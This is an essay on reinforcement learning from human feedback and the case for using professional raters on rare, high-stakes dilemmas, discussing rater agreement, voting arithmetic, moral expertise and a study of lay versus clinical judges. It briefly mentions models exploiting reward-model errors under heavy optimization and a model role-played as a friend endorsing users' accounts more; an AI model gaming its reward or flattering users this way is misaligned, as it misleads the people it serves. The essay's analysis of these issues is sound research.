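# Using professional feedback to cover rare but important ethical dilemmas in AI training data

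## How human feedback trains a model, and which dilemmas it misses

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's ratings or comparisons of its answers. Developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude have used it to shape which requests a model refuses, how much it hedges, and how it talks to someone in distress. Most of the people who give this feedback are lay raters, who have no professional training relevant to the question they are judging. That hardly matters when the request is to shorten an email. But some situations are so rare that an ordinary sample of requests contains few or none of them, and in some of these a bad answer can lead to someone's death. One proposal is to have clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and other professionals judge the answers in such cases, and to leave everything else to a broad crowd.

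### From comparisons to a trained model

Developers first train a language model on a very large body of text to predict what comes next. Given a question, the resulting model will continue the text rather than answer it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the three-step method behind InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In the first step, raters write good answers to some of about 13,000 prompts, and the model learns to imitate them.

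Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt and a rater ranks them. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. A blunt answer tells the user to practise a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking. A warmer one calls the panic a normal reaction, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. A rater who prefers the warmer answer produces one data point, which records that it beat the blunt answer for this prompt. OpenAI's raters ranked four to nine answers per prompt for about 33,000 prompts, and each ranking gives 6 to 36 such pairs.

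The developers use these pairs to train a second model, the reward model, which takes a prompt x and an answer y and returns a single score r(x, y). The gap between two scores stands for the odds that a rater would prefer one answer to the other:

P(A beats B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A gap of 0 means even odds, a gap of 1 means about 73% of choices should favour A, and a gap of 2 means about 88% should. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible, by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser)) over the pairs.

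That average combines the raters' judgments, usually without a vote, because a single contractor judged most of OpenAI's comparisons to save money. Suppose that raters choose the gentler answer 63% of the time on some type of prompt. The reward model's best fit is then to score the gentler answer about 0.5 higher, whether the raters form two settled camps or are all close to undecided. The average also gives each kind of case influence in proportion to how often it appears, and a reply to a suicidal user counts for no more than a summary of a Broadway play. In a set of 33,000 prompts that mirrored real use, a situation that occurs once in 1,000 prompts would appear about 33 times, and one that occurs once in 10,000 would appear about three times.

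In the last step, reinforcement learning, the model answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training algorithm adjusts the model to give answers that score higher. The developers subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the answers move away from those of the imitation stage, because too much optimization for the score leads the model to exploit the reward model's mistakes. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts and no new human labels at this step. The reward model replaces the raters here, and its scores are extrapolations for kinds of cases that were rare in its training data.

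How much these gaps matter depends on how well models apply lessons from common cases to rare ones, and the evidence from InstructGPT is mixed. More than 96% of its training data was in English, yet it could follow instructions in French and answer questions about computer code, although Ouyang and colleagues showed this with examples and did not measure it. But the model also accepted false premises. When asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. The researchers suspected that the training set contained too few prompts of that sort. The base model had presumably already learned French, whereas recognizing that a request should not be taken at face value requires judgment, and rare dilemmas seem closer to that case. Kirk, Bean and colleagues (2023), in *The Past, Present and Better Future of Feedback Learning*, a survey of 95 papers, treat how well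 lessons carry over as an open question. They argue that a model that has learned to handle Holocaust denial may cope with new wordings of it but still mishandle a claim that vaccines fail or a request for bomb-making instructions.

### Who did the judging

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI, a data-labelling company. It screened candidates on how well they recognised and responded to sensitive prompts, and how often they agreed with the researchers. Most of the people hired were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A separate group from the same vendors, who took no screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time, so the screening apparently did not make the contractors more consistent.

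Some of the project's choices left hard cases with little coverage. The researchers generally told raters to skip items they lacked the expertise to judge, which is sensible for quality but removes the items that need a professional. They also dropped an early question about whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because it forced raters to speculate about how someone would use the text. Raters did mark whether an answer encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, and whether it gave harmful advice, but these marks were too rare for the researchers to find statistically significant differences between their models. From this evidence, OpenAI could not have known whether its training had made the model better or worse at responding to a suicidal user.

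Anthropic relied more openly on lay workers to train its early assistant. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) collected about 80% of their data from workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. They vetted the workers' writing but not their choices, and let each worker decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would give about as good a return on investment as a smaller dataset checked more intensively. In a later check of about 320 comparisons, Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers picked the same answer only about 63% of the time. Bai and colleagues called this agreement poor, but suspected that their sample was unlucky. The ten-point gap from OpenAI's 73% doesn't show which crowd was better, because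 OpenAI measured agreement among raters rather than between workers and researchers.

Relying on crowdworkers was reasonable for the tasks Anthropic's researchers had in mind. They expected human feedback to be most useful where people have intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to write down, so they chose familiar conversational tasks. A crowd's errors cancel out when they are scattered, but not when nearly everyone lacks the same piece of knowledge or nobody checks. The crowdworkers often preferred answers with web links that did not work. In a test pair about US presidential elections, one answer admitted ignorance and suggested a web search, while the other fluently misstated the total number of electors as 270 instead of 538. The reward model scored the fluent answer much higher. This may be partly because people had written both answers and the reward model had trained only on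 machine-written ones, but a confident error about a drug interaction would still pose the same problem.

Both projects were typical of their time. Kirk and colleagues found that almost all the papers on feedback for large language models used crowdworkers, that most employed fewer than 100 people, and that only nine of 50 documented their workforce well.

According to Lambert, human feedback training is now one part of a longer process called post-training, which also includes reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. That method suits problems such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer. Lambert also describes a shift from human data towards synthetic data, including feedback from AI models. No program can check whether a reply to a person in crisis was the right one, so for dilemmas the judgment still has to come from people, or from a model following instructions that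 people wrote.

### Rare and serious at the same time

A rare high-stakes case has low prevalence and high potential harm. Prevalence is the share of messages, conversations or users in which a kind of case occurs, and the figure can change considerably depending on which unit is used. OpenAI has published prevalence estimates for suicidal conversations in ChatGPT. Harm is what a bad answer can do to the user or to somebody else. A case can have one property without the other. Requests for a limerick in Latin are rare, but a bad answer does no harm. Questions about how much of a common painkiller is safe to take are dangerous to get wrong, but they are probably frequent enough for an ordinary sample to include plenty.

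In health, for example, a user might mention, after a long conversation about insomnia, that they have chosen a date to die and ask for help with letters to their family. In law, a parent who fears a violent former partner might ask whether to take the children abroad in breach of a custody order. Advice to leave could expose the parent to prosecution, but advice to stay could keep the children in danger. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks with software tools and little supervision, can face the same kind of dilemma. An agent looking after a hospital's computer network overnight might detect an intruder when no human is awake to ask. Cutting the connection would protect the patient records but also take the bedside monitors offline.

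Some developers have deliberately sought out alarming material. In *BeaverTails*, Ji, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a dataset around prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, with more than 330,000 safety labels across 14 categories of harm, but they reported too few examples in categories such as child abuse. The prompts also came mostly from people trying to trick a model, for instance by asking how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. Training on such prompts helps a model learn to refuse, but prepares it poorly for cases like the parent with the custody order.

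### What "professional" means, and two kinds of coverage

Ji and colleagues describe their comparisons as "expert" data. The experts were 70 full-time crowdworkers with at least a college-level education, good English and experience of labelling text for commercial machine-learning projects. They were professional annotators, but annotation is a different skill from assessing a suicidal patient. When "expert" is used this loosely, readers can't easily tell what the annotators were qualified to judge. For *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract annotation details from 1,603 papers on language technology. They found that the papers included some information about annotators' expertise for 86.5% of annotation tasks, but about their training for only 18.7%.

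The term "professional rater" can mean at least three kinds of people: practitioners of the relevant field, such as psychiatrists or family lawyers; trained ethicists; and full-time annotators with neither background. Here it covers only the first two, and the third group counts as lay raters, however skilled they are at annotation. Whether someone counts as a professional also depends on the case, so a psychiatrist who judges the custody question is a lay rater for that item. A psychiatrist knows what tends to happen to patients after a given response, while a moral philosopher has practice in weighing conflicting duties. Either might write answers, grade them or draft the grading rules.

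Professionals could mainly improve case coverage, which is how many of the kinds of situation that matter appear in the training data. Perspective coverage is how many of the relevant groups and moral outlooks are represented among the raters. Kirk and colleagues list the gaps in each as separate problems, since feedback can never cover everything a model might face and crowdworkers are not representative of the people whom models affect. Fixing one problem may not fix the other. If a thousand raters from fifty countries compare answers to office emails, their feedback reflects many perspectives but doesn't cover custody disputes. A dozen psychiatrists from one hospital can judge many kinds of crisis if somebody finds or writes the cases, but they share a training and a professional culture. The 70 BeaverTails annotators also shared a cultural background, which their employers acknowledged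 as a limitation.

### Measuring agreement between raters

Inter-rater agreement is how often, or how far beyond chance, different raters give the same judgment of the same item. Raw agreement is simply the percentage of matching judgments. It is easy to read and it flatters raters whenever one label dominates, because two people who almost always answer "no" will match almost always, whatever they are looking at. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

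kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less agreement than chance. Suppose two raters read the same 1,000 conversations and each flags those that show a risk of suicide.

| Conversations each rater flags | Flagged by both | Raw agreement | Kappa |
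|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 490 | 98% | 0.96 |
| 20 | 10 | 98% | 0.49 |
| 20 | 0 | 96% | −0.02 |

In the bottom row, the raters never flag the same case, yet their raw agreement is still 96%. This is normal for rare, high-stakes cases, so a high agreement percentage on such a label is nearly worthless unless it is reported with the number of positive cases. The corrected score is limited too, because a handful of judgments can change it greatly when there are so few positives.

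Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to more than two raters, incomplete data and ordered scales. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement. In the audit of annotation practice, human annotators matched on 79.2% of entries, but the average alpha was 0.585. Kunilovskaya and colleagues attribute several such gaps between match rate and alpha to skewed labels. Alpha was negative for one very rare entry, annotators' nation of origin, and they warn against reading that as real disagreement. For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC), which is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the items. If every answer in a test is about equally good, the ICC can be near zero even if raters never differ by more than a point.

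Correcting for chance lowers the early agreement figures. If raters choosing between two answers would agree 50% of the time by chance, OpenAI's 73% corresponds to a kappa of about 0.45 and Anthropic's 63% to about 0.26. In BeaverTails, the crowdworkers agreed 81.68% of the time on whether an answer was safe, but only 60.91% of the time on which of two answers was less harmful, even though the rules required them to rank any safe answer above any unsafe one. A dilemma requires choosing the lesser harm, and on that task their agreement was not far above 50%. Higher agreement would not have shown that the raters were right, because two lay raters who both miss a veiled mention of suicide still agree with each other.

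## The arguments for asking professionals about rare cases

Supporters of professional feedback can base their case on the rarity of these dilemmas, on what lay raters don't know, or on what a rater is supposed to do. Rarity is the easiest to prove, but it isn't really an argument for using professionals in particular.

### Scarcity

Suppose one message in 10,000 involves a particular kind of dilemma. A random sample of 10,000 messages would contain one such message on average, but the chance that it contains none is (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000, or about 37%. To be 95% sure of finding at least one, a developer would have to draw about 30,000 messages. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten on average.

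Ten cases might be enough for a developer to notice the problem, but they are too few to teach a model much about it. Someone planning suicide could be a teenager after a break-up, a farmer in debt, or a patient in constant pain who wants to discuss assisted dying. A good reply to one may be a bad reply to another, and a sample of ten could easily miss one of these groups.

Training also gives the ten cases very little weight. If p is the share of rare cases in the data, then

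average loss = (1 − p) × (average loss on ordinary cases) + p × (average loss on rare cases)

Suppose that in every rare case the reward model scores a dangerous answer 2 points above the safe one that the rater chose. Each of these mistakes has a loss of about 2.13, which would fall to about 0.13 if the model scored the safe answer 2 points higher instead. But with p at 1 in 10,000, correcting all of these mistakes lowers the average loss by only 0.0002. Training could lower it just as much by raising the probability that the reward model gives to raters' choices on ordinary prompts from 60% to about 60.01%.

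A low weight on rare cases doesn't always do harm, because a large model can often learn the common lesson and the rare one together. It does harm when the two lessons conflict. Raters usually prefer an answer that does what the user asked, and a request for help with farewell letters looks much like any other writing request.

One remedy is oversampling, which means training the model on the rare cases more often than they occur. If a developer repeats each of the ten cases 100 times, they make up about 1% of the training data instead of 0.01%, but the developer still has only ten cases and ten judgments. If one of those judgments is wrong, the model trains on the error 100 times. It may also memorise the wording of the ten messages rather than learn what they have in common. Too much weight on crises could even teach a model to treat ordinary sadness as an emergency.

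It is better to collect 1,000 different cases, either by searching real conversations or by asking people to write them. Searching is difficult because the cases are so rare. Suppose that 10 of 100,000 messages contain a real case, and that an automatic filter catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Someone would then have to separate nine real cases from about 1,000 false alarms. The filter would also tend to miss cases unlike the ones its designers had in mind.

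Professionals could help at this stage, since an experienced clinician knows more of the ways people hint at suicide. But scarcity only shows that developers must look for rare cases. A company could do this without professionals by paying crowdworkers to write 1,000 conversations about a crisis and others to judge the answers. BeaverTails similarly used lay annotators to label answers to alarming prompts.

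### Events that feedback never covers

Deliberate collection doesn't help with a kind of event that nobody has thought of. L.A. Paul, a philosopher at Yale, raised this problem after a talk by Brian Christian, who wrote *The Alignment Problem*. An audience member transcribed her question in the forum post *A philosopher's critique of RLHF* (2022). Christian had described an early experiment in which people watched two videos of a simulated robot and chose the one closer to a backflip. Paul observed that this worked because the raters already knew what a backflip was. She was more concerned about entirely new kinds of events, and her examples included a pandemic, the internet, and a president who does not follow the rule of law.

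Paul argued that people are terrible at predicting or describing such events beforehand, and that a new event could invalidate comparisons raters had already made. In 2019, a rater might sensibly have preferred an answer that encouraged a lonely pensioner to visit friends more often. A few months later, during the COVID-19 pandemic, the same advice could have been dangerous. Christian replied by discussing models that express calibrated uncertainty, but Paul said this was a different problem, because being unsure whether a situation is A, B or C is different from facing a situation that fits none of the model's categories.

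One commenter on the post objected that developers could use human feedback to train a model to ask questions when it is confused. Another participant replied that the model would also have to be confused at the right times. This participant suggested exposing models to many surprising events in training, but knew of no such research at the time. Such training seems a reasonable partial answer, because a model might learn a general habit of caution from surprises unlike those it later encounters.

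Paul's objection also applies to professional raters, but it is weaker in some areas. Few lay people in 2018 had thought about how a pandemic would change everyday advice, whereas epidemiologists had been planning for one. Professionals can therefore reduce the number of events that nobody has considered, but some will remain. Paul also remarked that people can make judgments quickly after encountering something new. This is a reason to keep professionals available after a model's release, because a dataset finished before release won't contain their reactions to later events.

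### When more lay raters make the answer worse

Once a developer has found the rare cases, somebody has to judge the answers, and it matters a lot whether the typical lay rater is right more than half the time. Suppose a user has taken a prescribed sedative every night for two years and fears being addicted. One answer tells the user to throw the pills away tonight, and the other advises keeping to the usual dose until a doctor has planned a gradual reduction. The second answer is safer because suddenly stopping some sedatives can cause seizures, but a rater who doesn't know this may well admire the first for its firmness.

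Suppose that five people judge this pair independently, and that each has a 60% chance of choosing the safer answer. The majority is right if at least three of them are right, which has the probability

10 × 0.6³ × 0.4² + 5 × 0.6⁴ × 0.4 + 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.68

If each has a 40% chance of being right, the same calculation gives about 0.32. Under Condorcet's jury theorem, adding voters makes a majority more likely to be right when each voter is better than chance, and less likely when each is worse.

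| Number of raters | Each right 60% of the time | Each right 50% of the time | Each right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 50% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 50% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 50% | 2% |

If most raters choose the dangerous answer, the reward model learns to score it higher. More labels from the same kind of rater make that estimate more precise but don't reverse the ranking.

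A developer could also easily overlook the problem, because errors on rare items barely affect overall accuracy. Suppose lay raters are right 75% of the time on ordinary items and 40% of the time on an item that occurs once in 10,000. If the developer replaces single judgments with the majority vote of 25 people, overall accuracy rises from 75% to more than 99%, while accuracy on the rare item falls from 40% to 15%.

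A large enough group of lay raters can sometimes replace a professional. If each lay rater is right 60% of the time, a majority vote of 17 is about as accurate as one professional who is right 80% of the time. The choice then depends partly on cost. Professionals are indispensable only if the typical lay rater is wrong more often than right, or is so close to chance that the developer couldn't afford enough of them. That seems likely for questions about sedative withdrawal and unlikely for judging whether a reply to a grieving widow is cruel. A developer would have to find out for each kind of case, and has the least data for doing so when the case is rare.

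The theorem assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If 25 lay raters have all picked up the same myth about addiction from films, their errors are not independent, and their answers provide little more information than one rater's. Professionals can also share errors, because raters who learned from the same textbook tend to repeat its mistakes. The American Psychiatric Association classed homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, and before then a larger panel of psychiatrists would not necessarily have given better advice to a gay teenager.

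It also assumes that one of the two answers is correct, which developers and researchers often take for granted in ethics. *Beyond Verdicts* (Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, 2026) surveys 69 papers that test the moral competence of language models. Of these, 52 compared a model's judgments with a reference standard, such as the judgments of a crowd or of experts. Only ten assessed whether a judgment was reasonable regardless of whether it matched. The paper argues that where reasonable people can disagree, there is often no single correct answer to match. *Metaethical perspectives on 'benchmarking' AI ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2025) goes further and argues that nobody can build a benchmark for whether an AI system is ethical. LaCroix and Luccioni say such a benchmark assumes moral realism, roughly the view that moral claims are true or false whatever anyone thinks of them. They would rather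 researchers state which values they are measuring and whose values those are.

But a question with several acceptable answers can still have unacceptable ones. Reasonable people may disagree about whether the parent with the violent former partner should take the children abroad. They are much less likely to defend a reply that recommends the move without mentioning that it could be a crime. The arithmetic of voting may therefore apply to the narrower question of whether a reasonable person could defend an answer.

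### Three jobs for a rater

The purpose of a rater's judgment also depends on whether there is a correct answer. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that judgment can play, which developers often treat as one.

Under extension, raters apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to look at. The designers can overrule any rater who gets a case wrong, because the goal is only to reproduce what the designers would have decided. Coyne classifies OpenAI's work on InstructGPT as extension, partly because its researchers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences.

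When designers use feedback as evidence, raters tell them something they did not already know. This might be a fact about the world, such as whether a dose is dangerous, or about what a community believes, such as whether people would find a joke offensive. It would be irrational for the designers to ignore good evidence merely because they disagree with it.

When raters have authority, their judgments count because of who they are. Coyne compares such raters to a "mini-legislature" whose decisions give developers a reason to act even when the developers think those decisions are mistaken. He doubts that a single annotator could have this authority, but suggests that a group could gain it if it were a random or representative selection of the public and the developers agreed to respect its decisions.

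In Coyne's account, the role affects whom a developer should recruit and what to make of disagreement:

| Role | Whom to recruit | How to treat disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who reliably judge as the designers would | As noise |
| Evidence about a fact | People with relevant knowledge | As a sign that somebody is wrong |
| Evidence about a community's views | Usually a representative sample of that community | As part of the finding |
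| Authority | A random or representative selection of the public | As a dispute that needs a fair procedure |

The case for selecting professionals follows from the second row. If the question is whether sudden withdrawal from a drug is dangerous, a developer should give priority to people who know, and Coyne allows that it may exclude everyone else. But people can have relevant knowledge without credentials. Coyne cites standpoint epistemology, the view that people in a given social position may see things that outsiders miss, and concludes that evidence about harm should come from a diverse group. Someone who has survived a suicidal crisis or fled a violent partner may know how a particular sentence would sound at such a moment, which would make them a useful source of evidence alongside a psychiatrist.

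Choosing only professionals undermines a panel's authority if its decisions are supposed to be binding because it represents the public. A panel of psychiatrists, for example, excludes everyone without a medical degree. But Coyne thinks that evidence and authority can sometimes be combined. He points to the philosopher David Estlund, who argues that people have reason to respect a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. The two can also be separated, as in court, where a pathologist can testify about the cause of death without voting on the verdict. A developer could similarly have professionals brief a representative panel, which would then make the decision.

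Coyne also warns about what he calls misattribution. A company might announce that it relies on clinicians' independent judgment while discarding every clinician who disagrees with its policy. The clinicians would then be extending the designers' views, but they would appear partly responsible for harmful answers. This is a serious risk of using professionals, because their reputation is one of the things a company gains by hiring them. Coyne sees an advantage in the extension role because it leaves responsibility with the developer.

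His main recommendation is to split annotation into separate dimensions and choose the role that suits each one. In his examples, he would let designers decide on tone and people with relevant knowledge judge the accuracy of advice on medication. He would leave it to a representative body to decide whether a model should take a position on who won the 2020 US presidential election or refuse to answer. That question has a factual answer, but he thinks refusing to give it raises an issue of democratic legitimacy.

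The request for farewell letters could be split in the same way. Clinicians could judge whether an answer recognises the danger and whether its advice is likely to reduce it, although psychiatrists do not always agree on this. The company could decide how formal the model should sound. A representative group has a better claim to decide whether the model should ever alert somebody against the user's wishes, because that decision sets a person's privacy against their safety and would apply to everyone who uses the product.

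If the judgment is split into dimensions, someone still has to decide how much each one counts when they conflict. Coyne acknowledges this large problem. He replies that any method of training on a single score involves such a weighting, and that developers can ask whether the weighting itself calls for extension, evidence or authority. That is true, but in a dilemma the weighting is most of what has to be decided. A clinician, a lawyer and a member of the public may agree entirely on how dangerous, lawful and intrusive each answer is, and still disagree about which one the model should give.

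### Whether anyone is a moral expert

If there were experts on how to weigh such considerations, developers could treat the weighting as another question of evidence and ask them. Philosophers have argued for decades about whether such experts exist.

Around the middle of the twentieth century, several leading British philosophers denied that their profession could offer moral guidance. A.J. Ayer held that moral judgments express attitudes and so cannot be true or false, and thought it silly and presumptuous for a philosopher to pose as a champion of virtue. C.D. Broad wrote that moral philosophers had no information about right and wrong that the public lacked. Gilbert Ryle argued that knowing the difference between right and wrong involves caring about it, and that being honest therefore does not make someone an expert in anything.

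The philosopher Peter Singer answered them in a 1972 article, *Moral Experts*. Against Ryle, he argued that honesty and charity are fairly simple until they conflict. He asked whether someone who is overpaid by a wealthy man should tell him or give the money to famine relief. Caring about doing right doesn't settle this. A person also has to gather information, decide which of it is relevant, combine it with a basic moral position, and guard against self-interest, all of which are difficult. Singer concluded that someone who is familiar with moral concepts and arguments and has plenty of time can reasonably be expected to reach a soundly based conclusion more often than someone who lacks both. This matters for AI training because Singer thought expertise helps with conflicts between values, which the hardest training cases involve, and because crowdworkers rarely have much time.

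Critics have raised several objections to this position. Cheryl Noble, a lawyer trained in philosophy, complained that philosophers in applied ethics had put technical skill above moral wisdom (*Ethics and Experts*, 1982). David Archard's objection is probably the most important. He argued that philosophers ultimately test their theories against common-sense morality, which ordinary people already know how to use. They would reject a theory, for example, if it implied that torturing a child for amusement was permissible. On this view, philosophers are better at building a system of moral judgments but have no better access to the beliefs that support it. The argument doesn't depend on disagreement among philosophers or on doubts about whether morality is objective. Archard added that autonomy and democracy give philosophers reasons not to want others to defer to them.

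In *Moral Philosophers Are Moral Experts! A Reply to David Archard*, Gordon (2014) claims to refute the argument from common-sense morality. One weakness of that argument is that two people can start from the same beliefs and differ greatly in how well they reason from them. Common sense is also clearest in familiar situations, and is less useful to an AI agent that must choose between patients' records and their bedside monitors.

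Lohmar (2021), in *Future Selves and Present Moral Philosophers*, defends moral expertise by comparing moral philosophers with a person who is unsure whether it would be wrong to accept a certain job. Such a person will often take time, look up facts, consider similar cases and talk to friends, because they expect their later judgment to be more accurate than their first reaction. Lohmar argues that moral philosophers have the same advantages to a greater degree. They spend far longer on moral questions, they have training in logic and moral concepts, they know the main theories, and their colleagues object when they go wrong. If preparation helps an ordinary person with one decision, it would be odd if it didn't help philosophers with moral questions in general.

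The argument depends on whether long reflection brings philosophers closer to the truth or only makes them better at defending what they already believed. Lohmar considers the second possibility and expects criticism from colleagues to correct for it. Researchers have tested philosophers' judgments in experiments, which are probably a better way to settle the question than argument. Lohmar doesn't claim to show that philosophers are as reliable about morality as doctors are about medicine.

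Lohmar's defence of philosophers relies on an assumption that also supports polling lay people. To show that philosophers are reliable in absolute terms, and not just more reliable than others, he assumes that the average person does somewhat better than chance on moral questions. If so, the majority vote of a large enough group of independent lay raters would do very well, and might do better than a single philosopher. One can reply that most people are still wrong on some questions, and history provides examples. But then a developer needs some way to tell which questions those are.

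A developer assessing a psychiatrist can look at what happened to the psychiatrist's patients. No comparable record exists for moral judgments, so moral experts are hard to identify even if they exist. The philosopher Sarah McGrath has argued that people are not in a position to consider their own moral judgment more credible than that of people who disagree with them. Sherman (2014) challenges that argument in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*. The difficulty of identifying moral experts may also help explain why most people are happy to take a doctor's word about a drug but uneasy about taking anyone's word about right and wrong. *Moral Deference and Deference to an Epistemic Peer* attributes this unease to how odd it is, on any subject, to defer to someone who is no better placed to judge than oneself.

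### Knowing what will happen and deciding what matters

The strongest case for professional raters concerns consequences, and much of this dispute has little bearing on it. Bertrand Russell shared Ayer's doubts about moral knowledge but, as Singer (2015) recounts in *From Moral Neutrality to Effective Altruism*, he accepted that people can reason scientifically about how to achieve a given end. Somebody who wants to maximise happiness can study whether capital punishment does so, but the result guides only people who share that end.

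Most of what a developer could learn from professionals is factual. A family lawyer can estimate how a court would treat a parent who took the children abroad, and whether an emergency order might protect them sooner. A nurse can say how long patients in intensive care would be safe if their monitors went offline, and a security engineer can say how much data an intruder might copy in that time. Someone who rejects the idea of moral expertise can still accept these people as experts. Their estimates will sometimes resolve a case, because many apparent dilemmas disappear when someone points out an option the user hadn't considered.

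When a real conflict remains, the estimates don't determine how to resolve it. Someone can know that disconnecting a network would put two patients at a small risk and still not know how much risk to patients is worth accepting to protect the privacy of 50,000 records. Moral philosophers may help, but Singer's account of his method suggests that the help is limited. Much of his work consists of arguments that people's moral beliefs are inconsistent, and such arguments leave people to choose which belief to give up. For instance, many people who believe in the equal worth of all human life also accept that doctors may withdraw a respirator from a patient who will never regain consciousness. Singer thinks that this permission rests on a judgment about the quality of the patient's life, but he grants that somebody could escape his conclusion by deciding that withdrawing the respirator is wrong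 after all.

Even those who believe in moral expertise can therefore deny that it confers a right to decide. In an exchange of letters with Shannon in the *New York Review of Books*, Singer disavowed the view that ethical argument on important public questions should be left to philosophers. Dowding also argues that knowing better than others what is moral is not a reason to give someone authority. In the discussion of Paul's question, a commenter on the forum post made a similar point by distinguishing two kinds of uncertainty. In some cases the right answer is obvious to people and the model merely hasn't learned it. In others, several answers are compatible with what people value, and choosing one helps to determine what they will value later. Professional knowledge can correct a model in the first kind of case, but it gives professionals no special claim to make the choice in the second.

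In practice, predictions and value judgments are hard to separate. A psychiatrist who calls an answer "unsafe" has made a prediction and has also decided how much risk is too much. Professional rules also mix the two. When a law requires therapists to warn a potential victim, a legislature or court has decided how to weigh confidentiality against safety, and a therapist who applies the law is reporting that public decision rather than a private opinion. Such a rule may not carry over to a chatbot, which usually can't verify what a user tells it and may be talking to millions of people. To separate predictions from value judgments, a developer could ask professionals what they expect to happen after each answer, and how confident they are, before asking which answer they prefer.

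## Experiments that compare professionals with lay raters

Experiments can partly answer whether professionals would give better feedback than a crowd. Some researchers have asked professionals and lay people to judge the same answers. Others have asked both groups to write answers for someone else to judge. Human feedback training relies on both judging and writing, which are different skills. A nurse may see at once what is wrong with a reply to a frightened patient and still write a clumsy one herself.

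### Judging replies to people in distress

Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, studied what lay people notice in a supportive reply. They had GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, answer 2,991 posts from Reddit communities where people vent or ask for advice. The model answered each post in three styles. In the default style, it received no instruction about its role. In the other two, it was told that it was the poster's close friend or the poster's licensed therapist.

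The researchers defined three kinds of behaviour with the help of a clinical psychologist and measured them in the replies. Soothing means comforting the person, for instance by calling their feelings understandable or affirming their worth. Reframing means offering another interpretation, explaining the person's reaction, or gently questioning their moral judgment. Endorsing means agreeing with the person about why something happened or who was to blame, or intensifying their emotion. Suppose a woman writes that her sister skipped her birthday party out of jealousy. "That must have hurt" soothes her, "Could something else have kept her away?" reframes the event, and "She has always envied you" endorses her account.

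Two other language models scored nearly 9,000 replies. Compared with the default, the friend soothed more (by 0.35 standard deviations), endorsed more (0.21) and reframed slightly less (0.08). The therapist soothed more (0.48), endorsed less (0.10) and reframed more (0.22). The friend and the therapist therefore differed by about 0.3 standard deviations on both endorsing and reframing, a noticeable but not large difference. The friend agreed with the user's explanation of events 13 percentage points more often than the therapist did.

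Chi and colleagues then recruited two clinically trained annotators from a university's professional counselling programme to code 60 of the replies without knowing which style each one came from. Separately, 94 American adults from Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants, rated a pool of 90 replies that included those 60. Each adult read one post with its three replies, looked for the same behaviours, and rated each reply's helpfulness from 0 to 4.

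The lay raters found the styles about equally helpful, with mean ratings of 2.73 for the default, 2.87 for the friend and 2.78 for the therapist. The estimated difference between friend and therapist was 0.10 points (90% confidence interval −0.08 to 0.27), so lay raters did not appear to mark the friend down for endorsing more. A reward model trained on these ratings would have learned very little about whether to agree with a user's account of events or question it.

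This is more worrying because the lay raters often missed the endorsement, rather than noticing it and approving of it. Both clinical annotators marked a form of endorsing as present in 30 instances, and a majority of the lay raters marked it in only 18 of those (60%). When both annotators marked it as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

| | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
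| Agreement between the two clinical annotators (kappa) | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.40 |
| Agreement between individual lay raters (ICC) | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| Agreement between the average lay score and the average clinical score (kappa) | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.41 |
| Confirmed instances that the lay majority detected | 86% | 67% | 60% |

The clinical annotators also found endorsing hard to judge. The kappa between the two of them was 0.40, with a confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The average lay score matched the average clinical score about as well as the two clinical annotators matched each other. These two levels of agreement aren't strictly comparable, because averaging removes individual quirks, but they suggest that lay people recognize some of what clinicians recognize and that much of the problem is noise.

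A standard formula estimates how many raters it would take to average the noise away. If single raters have an ICC of r, the reliability of the mean of k raters is

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For endorsing, where r is 0.08, the average of three lay ratings has a reliability of only about 0.21. Reaching 0.80 would take about 46 lay raters per reply, compared with about ten for soothing. Even a stable lay average could differ from a clinician's view.

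The 60% detection rate also makes lay people look somewhat worse than they are. Chi and colleagues counted an instance as real only when both clinical annotators had marked it, so neither annotator could miss one. A third clinician would probably have missed some too. A fairer test would use one panel of clinicians to set the standard and then compare other clinicians and lay people against it.

The clinical annotators coded what the replies contained and did not rate how helpful they were, so they might have liked the friend's replies just as much. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that endorsing is sometimes appropriate, for example when someone really has suffered an injustice, and they did not measure how the replies affected anyone. The experiment shows that a general question about helpfulness can miss a difference that people with clinical training can partly see when told what to look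 for, but it doesn't show that professionals would have preferred better answers.

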